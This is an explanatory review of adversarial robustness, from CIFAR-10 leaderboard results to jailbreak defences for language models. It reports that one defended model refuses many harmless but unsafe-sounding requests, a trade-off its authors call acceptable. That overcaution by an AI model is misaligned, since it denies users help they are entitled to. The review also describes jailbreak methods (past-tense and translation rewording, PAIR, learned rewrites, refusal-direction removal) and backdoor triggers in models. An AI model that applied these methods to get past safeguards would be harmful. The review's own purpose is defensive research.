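In April 2026, the best network on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at the 8/255 limit had 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% accuracy on ordinary images. The network comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first in June. Mądry and colleagues' method has 44.04% robust accuracy on the same leaderboard. *VanillaBench* counts 98 robust models in this category, all from 2018 to 2024, so newer methods may be missing.

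Much of the improvement came with larger networks and more images. One group on the leaderboard trained three networks of different sizes in 2021, each with 100 million synthetic images:

| Network | Ordinary images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 87.35% | 58.50% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 87.50% | 63.38% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 88.74% | 66.10% |

The numbers in the WideResNets' names are their depth and relative width. The larger networks were much more robust but hardly more accurate on ordinary images, as one would expect if robust classification needs a more complicated decision boundary.

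The leading network used 300 million synthetic images, or 6,000 for every real training image in CIFAR-10. The best result on the leaderboard without any additional images is 58.09%, almost 16 points lower. The two networks also differ in size and training method, so data alone may not explain the gap. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) varied the number of synthetic images from none to 50 million and found that using more of them remains important. It also used the internal representations of a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, as an additional training signal for classifiers, which improved ordinary and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

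On CIFAR-10, the most robust network on RobustBench has an ordinary accuracy only 1.1 points below the 94.78% of the standard network listed for comparison. This gap may well understate the accuracy lost to adversarial training, because the robust network is a WideResNet-94-16 trained with 300 million additional images, while the standard one is a much smaller WideResNet-28-10. Leaderboard averages also mix the effect of adversarial training with differences in design, so *VanillaBench* collects the standard accuracies of the architectures that robust models use. When Mądry and colleagues kept the architecture the same, adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy by 7.9 points.

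Combining a standard network with a robust one recovers some of the accuracy on ordinary images that is lost in adversarial training. One such combination on the leaderboard scores 95.19% on ordinary images, 1.5 points above the leading network, and 69.71% under attack, 4 points below it.

The gap between accuracy on ordinary images and accuracy under attack is larger on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, the most robust network on RobustBench scores 75.22% on ordinary images and 42.66% under attack. Even on CIFAR-10, which is easier, an attacker who can change each pixel value by at most 8/255 can still change the leading network's answer on about a fifth of the images it classifies correctly.

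## Covering the range of attacks on language models

Researchers defending an image classifier can specify exactly which changes it has to withstand, such as every change of at most 8 levels per colour value. Developers of language models have no such specification of the attacks their models will face. The usual attack on a chat model is a jailbreak, a prompt that leads the model to write something harmful that its developers trained it to refuse.

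### What changes with text

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker can replace, delete or add tokens but cannot shift one slightly, so text has no equivalent of the small steps used in attacks like PGD. The number of changed tokens is also a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. Adding the single token "not" to a sentence reverses its meaning, while a translation keeps the meaning even though nearly every token is different. A small ε-ball therefore cannot contain all the rewordings of a request.

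Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that the limit on image attacks also kept the true class fixed, which ruled out uninteresting attacks such as replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. A chat model that writes something harmful has failed whatever the prompt was, so researchers usually allow any prompt. They mostly use another language model to judge whether a reply is harmful, but that model makes mistakes, and many implementations count any reply other than a refusal as a successful attack.

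A low attack success rate is also weaker evidence of robustness for text than for images. PGD fools an undefended image classifier on almost every image. Automated attacks typically succeed considerably less than 100% of the time even against undefended language models, according to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), and human attackers still do better. A defence can therefore look strong because the automated attack missed inputs that would have broken it.

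### Non-robust features in text

The definition by Ilyas and colleagues needs a label, a feature and a perturbation set, and the first two carry over easily to language models. Suppose half the requests in a model's safety training are harmful (y = +1) and half are harmless (y = −1). Let f be +1 for a blunt question in the present tense and −1 for anything else, and suppose f is +1 for 80% of the harmful requests and 20% of the harmless ones. The average of y·f is then 0.6, so the feature is useful. If an attacker puts every harmful request into the past tense, f becomes −1 for all of them and the average falls to −0.2, so the feature is non-robust.

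For language models, the perturbation set has to contain only rewordings that ask for the same thing, although nobody can write that set down as a formula. If the attacker could substitute any prompt, no feature would be robust, because the attacker could replace a harmful request with a harmless one. The definition of a robust feature also covers only how a model reads the request. A model might recognise a request as harmful and still answer it, and no feature of the input fully describes that failure.

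In language models, the equivalent of a direction that training leaves undetermined is a kind of wording that safety training does not contain. A forum comment, *A frame for thinking about adversarial attacks vs jailbreaks*, makes a similar distinction between attacks that recombine a model's useful circuits in pathological ways and attacks that exploit training's failure to specify what the model should do.

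Real failures are often hard to assign to one explanation. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) note in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that putting a request into the past tense or another language can be enough to get past a model's safety training. The model may have learned that harmful requests come in the present tense, or it may never have learned how to handle the past tense.

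### Perturbing embeddings instead of words

A language model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers. Continuous adversarial training uses gradient steps to change the embeddings of a harmful request until the model is likely to comply, then trains the model to refuse the altered version. This takes much less computation than searching for harmful prompts word by word.

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, asked why it protects against changes to the words themselves. They studied a simplified transformer that reads N worked examples of a regression problem and predicts the next answer. If an attacker can move the last M examples by up to ρ each, the error is at most of the order of

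$$\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4} + 1,$$

where ε is the limit on embedding changes during training and the σ_i are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions. A larger ε lowers the bound.

The theorem covers inputs that an attacker can change continuously, so it does not apply to discrete tokens. A smaller bound on the error also does not necessarily mean a better model. For a fixed embedding matrix, Fu and Wang's formula for the trained model gives predictions that shrink to zero as ε grows. A model that always predicts zero is hard to manipulate but not useful, like a chat model that refuses every request.

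In tests on real models, training Vicuna-7B on perturbed embeddings cut the success rate of an attack that appends an optimised string of tokens from 84.6% to 12.6%, and that of PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting the request, from 64.4% to 7.8%. But the share of ordinary answers that a judge preferred to those of a reference model also fell, from 77% to 37% for Vicuna-7B and from 91% to 16% for Mistral-7B.

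When Fu and Wang then added a penalty that evens out the singular values, Vicuna's share rose to 65%, with slightly weaker protection. But they also cut the weight on the adversarial loss from 0.5 to 0.1, which may explain much of the improvement, since changing the strength of the penalty made no consistent difference.

### Training prompts and all harmful prompts

Hu and colleagues argue that continuous adversarial training searches thoroughly around each training prompt but uses too few prompts. They distinguish two averages of the worst-case loss:

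$$R_{\text{emp}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\delta\in\Delta}L(x_i+\delta,\,y_i), \qquad R_{\text{pop}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q}\left[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}L(x+\delta,\,y)\right].$$

The first covers the n prompts in the training set, and the second covers the distribution q of all prompts that lead to harmful replies in natural language. A model can do well on the first and badly on the second.

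They also separate model-specific prompts, which work on one model, from data-specific prompts, which tend to work on many models because those models learned from similar text. This resembles the distinction between adversarial bugs and predictive features in images, but differs because a data-specific prompt only has to be a natural way of arriving at a harmful reply and need not change a signal that predicts the label.

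Hu and colleagues used a diffusion language model to generate more prompts and get closer to the second average. An ordinary language model writes from left to right, from prompt to reply, but a diffusion model learns to fill in blanks anywhere in a text, so it can start from a harmful reply and fill in a prompt that might have led to it. For each of 100 harmful behaviours, they generated 1,000 prompts and kept the 16 that worked best against the model they wanted to protect. They then ran continuous adversarial training on these prompts and called the whole method distributional adversarial training.

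They tested it on 100 behaviours from a separate benchmark. The table gives the percentage for which an attack on Llama3-8B succeeded:

| Training added to Llama3-8B | Prompts from a diffusion model | Random changes to the text | Any of five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 99 | 100 |
| Perturbed embeddings | 88 | 0 | 88 |
| Perturbed internal activations | 94 | 0 | 94 |
| Perturbed embeddings and optimised token strings | 77 | 2 | 77 |
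| Diffusion prompts without perturbations | 23 | 88 | 88 |
| Distributional adversarial training | 32 | 0 | 36 |

After distributional adversarial training, at least one attack succeeded against Qwen2.5-14B for 18% of behaviours, compared with 75% and 93% after two earlier methods. Training on varied prompts alone protected Llama3-8B against other natural prompts but hardly at all against random changes to the text, while training on perturbed embeddings alone did the reverse.

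The size of the improvement depends heavily on one test, the diffusion prompts, which used the same kind of generator as the training. The other four attacks together would break between 8 and 18 of the 100 behaviours on Llama3-8B after distributional training, and between 13 and 17 after training on perturbed embeddings. On Qwen2.5-14B, the new method and the better of the two earlier ones would be about equal without the diffusion prompts. These prompts are still a serious test, since they transferred to other models much better than the other attacks Hu and colleagues compared. But the five attacks include neither past-tense rewording nor translation, the two failures that motivated the work.

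Two further experiments support the emphasis on variety. Training on 16 prompts per behaviour instead of 1 cut the success rate of diffusion prompts from 54% to 22%. When Hu and colleagues trained on the 16 least effective prompts instead of the 16 most effective, the success rate was 61% rather than 22%. A single effective prompt per behaviour gave better protection than 16 ineffective ones, so the amount of data does not explain the result.

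Their theorem adds less. If the loss lies between −M and M, and the generator's prompts differ from natural ones by an average total variation distance v, the average loss on generated prompts is within 2Mv of R_pop. Total variation distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Small differences at each word add up over a whole prompt, so v may well be close to 1, which would make the bound almost uninformative. The theorem also assumes the prompts come straight from the generator, but the training used a small selection of the most effective ones.

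The protection reduced Llama3-8B's compliance with harmless requests that merely sound dangerous from 66% to 46%, the same level as after training on perturbed embeddings. The model's score on a broad test of knowledge did not change.

### One attack family or a learned mixture

The 16 good and 16 bad prompts are compared on effectiveness, but the comparison does not vary the family of attack they come from. Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) varied the family in *CHASE*. They used reinforcement learning to train one language model to rewrite harmful requests so that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would answer them. They gave this attacker model no examples of known jailbreaks. Its reward was a score for getting past the refusal multiplied by a score for keeping the original intent, so turning a harmful request into a harmless one earned no reward. They then trained Llama to refuse the successful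 rewrites, first with reinforcement learning and then by fine-tuning on good refusals mixed with ordinary helpful answers.

For the controlled comparison, they repeated the defender's training with prompts from PAIR in place of the learned rewrites and kept the rest of the pipeline the same. They measured harm with the StrongREJECT score,

$$\text{score} = (1-r)\,\frac{c+s-2}{8},$$

where r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and a judge model rates how convincing (c) and how specific (s) the reply is, from 1 to 5. A refusal scores 0, and a harmful reply rated 4 on both scales scores 0.75. The average score is therefore not an attack success rate. Under PAIR on one benchmark, the refusal rate stayed at 11% after training on the learned rewrites, yet the score fell by 20% because the replies were less useful to an attacker.

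The table averages the scores over two benchmarks:

| Attack used in the test | Before training | Trained on PAIR | Trained on learned rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| Tree search over rewrites | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| Evolving prompts by mutation | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| Persuasion techniques | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Translation | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| All five | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.27 |

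Training on PAIR lowered the overall average by 28.6%, and training on the learned rewrites lowered it by 43.2%. The first figure includes results against PAIR itself. Without PAIR, the reductions are about 9% and 51%, so the difference is much larger on unfamiliar attacks. Training on PAIR hardly helped even against tree search, which also refines prompts using the target's replies.

The experiment shows that the choice of training prompts matters a lot, but it does not measure how broad either set is. The learned rewrites also came from an attacker trained against this model, which may have made them more useful for defending it. Training a third defender on the same number of prompts from several known families would show how much variety alone contributes.

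The trained model refused none of 100 ordinary harmless requests, but complied with only 44% of 250 harmless requests designed to sound unsafe, and with 8% of those set in games or fiction. Markasserithodi and colleagues say that it classifies requests by their framing rather than the user's intent, and argue that this is an acceptable trade-off because so many jailbreaks use fiction. Fictional framing is then a useful but fragile signal, because it predicts attacks in the training data but an attacker can choose another framing. Two more rounds of training the attacker and the defender against each other raised the overall reduction to 76%, but translation attacks on one benchmark still scored higher than before any training.

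A learned mixture could cover future attacks if those attacks reuse old methods. In *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) extracted the techniques from 32 attack papers and found that combinations of a few earlier techniques could account for later ones. Training on varied combinations improved robustness to unseen attacks, and they report that the number of techniques covered mattered, not just the amount of data.

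### Perturbing internal activations

These methods all need prompts that resemble the attacks to come. Latent adversarial training tries to reach failures for which nobody has written a prompt. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split a network into lower layers f and upper layers g and perturb the activations that pass between them:

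$$\min_\theta\ \sum_i\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\left(g(f(x_i)+\delta),\ y_i\right).$$

They expect that a failure hard to trigger from the input may be easier to trigger partway through the network, where the representation is more abstract. They do not assume that an attacker can reach the activations.

The researchers plotted an image network's ordinary accuracy against its accuracy under 18 unfamiliar attacks. Latent training improved the area under this curve by 68% more than training on perturbed pixels did. For a text classifier, the advantage was only about 1%. They chose the layer by comparing ordinary and robust performance, which may make the method look better than it is if the comparison used the same attacks. They also tried to remove backdoors from Llama-2-7B without using the triggers that had been planted to set off a chosen response. Latent training did better than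 embedding perturbations on one dataset and worse on another, and some settings strengthened a backdoor.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, used perturbations that make a particular harmful reply more likely, rather than ones that raise the loss in general. On Llama3-8B, an attack that supplies the start of the model's reply succeeded 48.8% of the time before training, 13.5% after training on refusals alone and 6.8% after adding embedding and latent perturbations. These figures do not separate the effect of the latent perturbations from that of the embedding perturbations.

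The backdoor results are stronger evidence that latent perturbations can help remove failures developers don't know about. Sheshadri and colleagues took models with planted phrases that triggered harmful behaviour and trained them without using those phrases. A reward model then scored the models' replies to prompts containing the phrases, giving safer replies higher scores. In four of the models, scores ranged from −8.7 to −1.3 after ordinary preference training and from 0 to 2.8 when the training included latent perturbations.

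Newer tests of latent adversarial training are less favourable. Hu and colleagues tested the model that Sheshadri and colleagues released, and diffusion prompts succeeded for 94% of behaviours (third row of the table of attacks on Llama3-8B). Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, found that Casper and colleagues' version concentrated refusal in fewer directions inside Llama-2-7B. Two directions accounted for about 74% of the variance in the difference between harmful and harmless requests, compared with 54% in the original model. When they removed each model's own refusal direction, the latent-trained model refused 17% of harmful requests, the original 20% and a model trained on perturbed embeddings 38%. The first two figures are too close to tell apart, and Casper and colleagues' defence is not designed to withstand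 attacks that, like this one, require access to the activations.

Later methods mostly change how the perturbations are chosen or found. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) describes a search that takes less compute because it uses a smaller model with only the most important neurons. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) describes perturbations that push a model to agree with undesirable statements about its personality. *Steering Beyond the Support* simulates the activations of a jailbroken model without using any known jailbreak.

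### Whether an input could produce these activations

Most perturbed activations do not correspond exactly to any prompt. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 10¹⁰² prompts of 20 tokens, but they produce only isolated points in a continuous space. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that real inputs cannot produce every internal state, and see this as the source of the method's potential. They also keep each neuron within its range in the current batch, but this still allows impossible combinations. For example, if two neurons are always either both 0 or both 1, a perturbation can still set one to 0 and the other to 1.

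Training against latent perturbations can still be useful when some of the perturbed states are impossible to reach from any real input. If the perturbation set contains every state that real attacks produce, a model that withstands the whole set also withstands those attacks. The set covers a rewording x′ of a training prompt x only if the length of f(x′) − f(x) is at most ε, where f gives the model's activations. One could check this by running known jailbreaks through a model and measuring how far they move its activations. Casper and colleagues say that the size of a latent perturbation is hard to interpret or to choose in a principled way.

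A larger limit would not solve the problem by itself. Hu and colleagues effectively removed the limit when they trained on perturbed embeddings, so only the number of search steps restricted the attack. Diffusion prompts still succeeded for 88% of behaviours. The search favours changes that raise the loss fastest, and these may seldom resemble a natural rewording. It also keeps the number of tokens fixed, so it cannot reproduce a prompt that wraps the request in an extra paragraph.

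### What this implies for coverage

The results fit the idea that training fixes a model's behaviour only in the directions it covers. Diffusion prompts and perturbed embeddings each protected against attacks that the other missed, and training on PAIR gave little protection against other families of attack. However, much of the gain from varied prompts may be ordinary generalisation. Natural prompts that a model has not learned to refuse are similar to realistic adversarial images, which Stutz, Hein and Schiele argued a network should classify better with more training data.

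None of these studies isolates non-robust features. Both explanations predict that varied wording will help, because it fills gaps in the training data and also weakens any link between a particular wording and the label. To test which explanation accounts for the past-tense failure, researchers could train one model on data in which past-tense requests are nearly always harmless, and another on data with no past-tense requests. If only the first model answered harmful requests in the past tense, the cause would be a fragile signal that predicts the label. If both did so equally often, the gap in the data would be enough to explain the failure.
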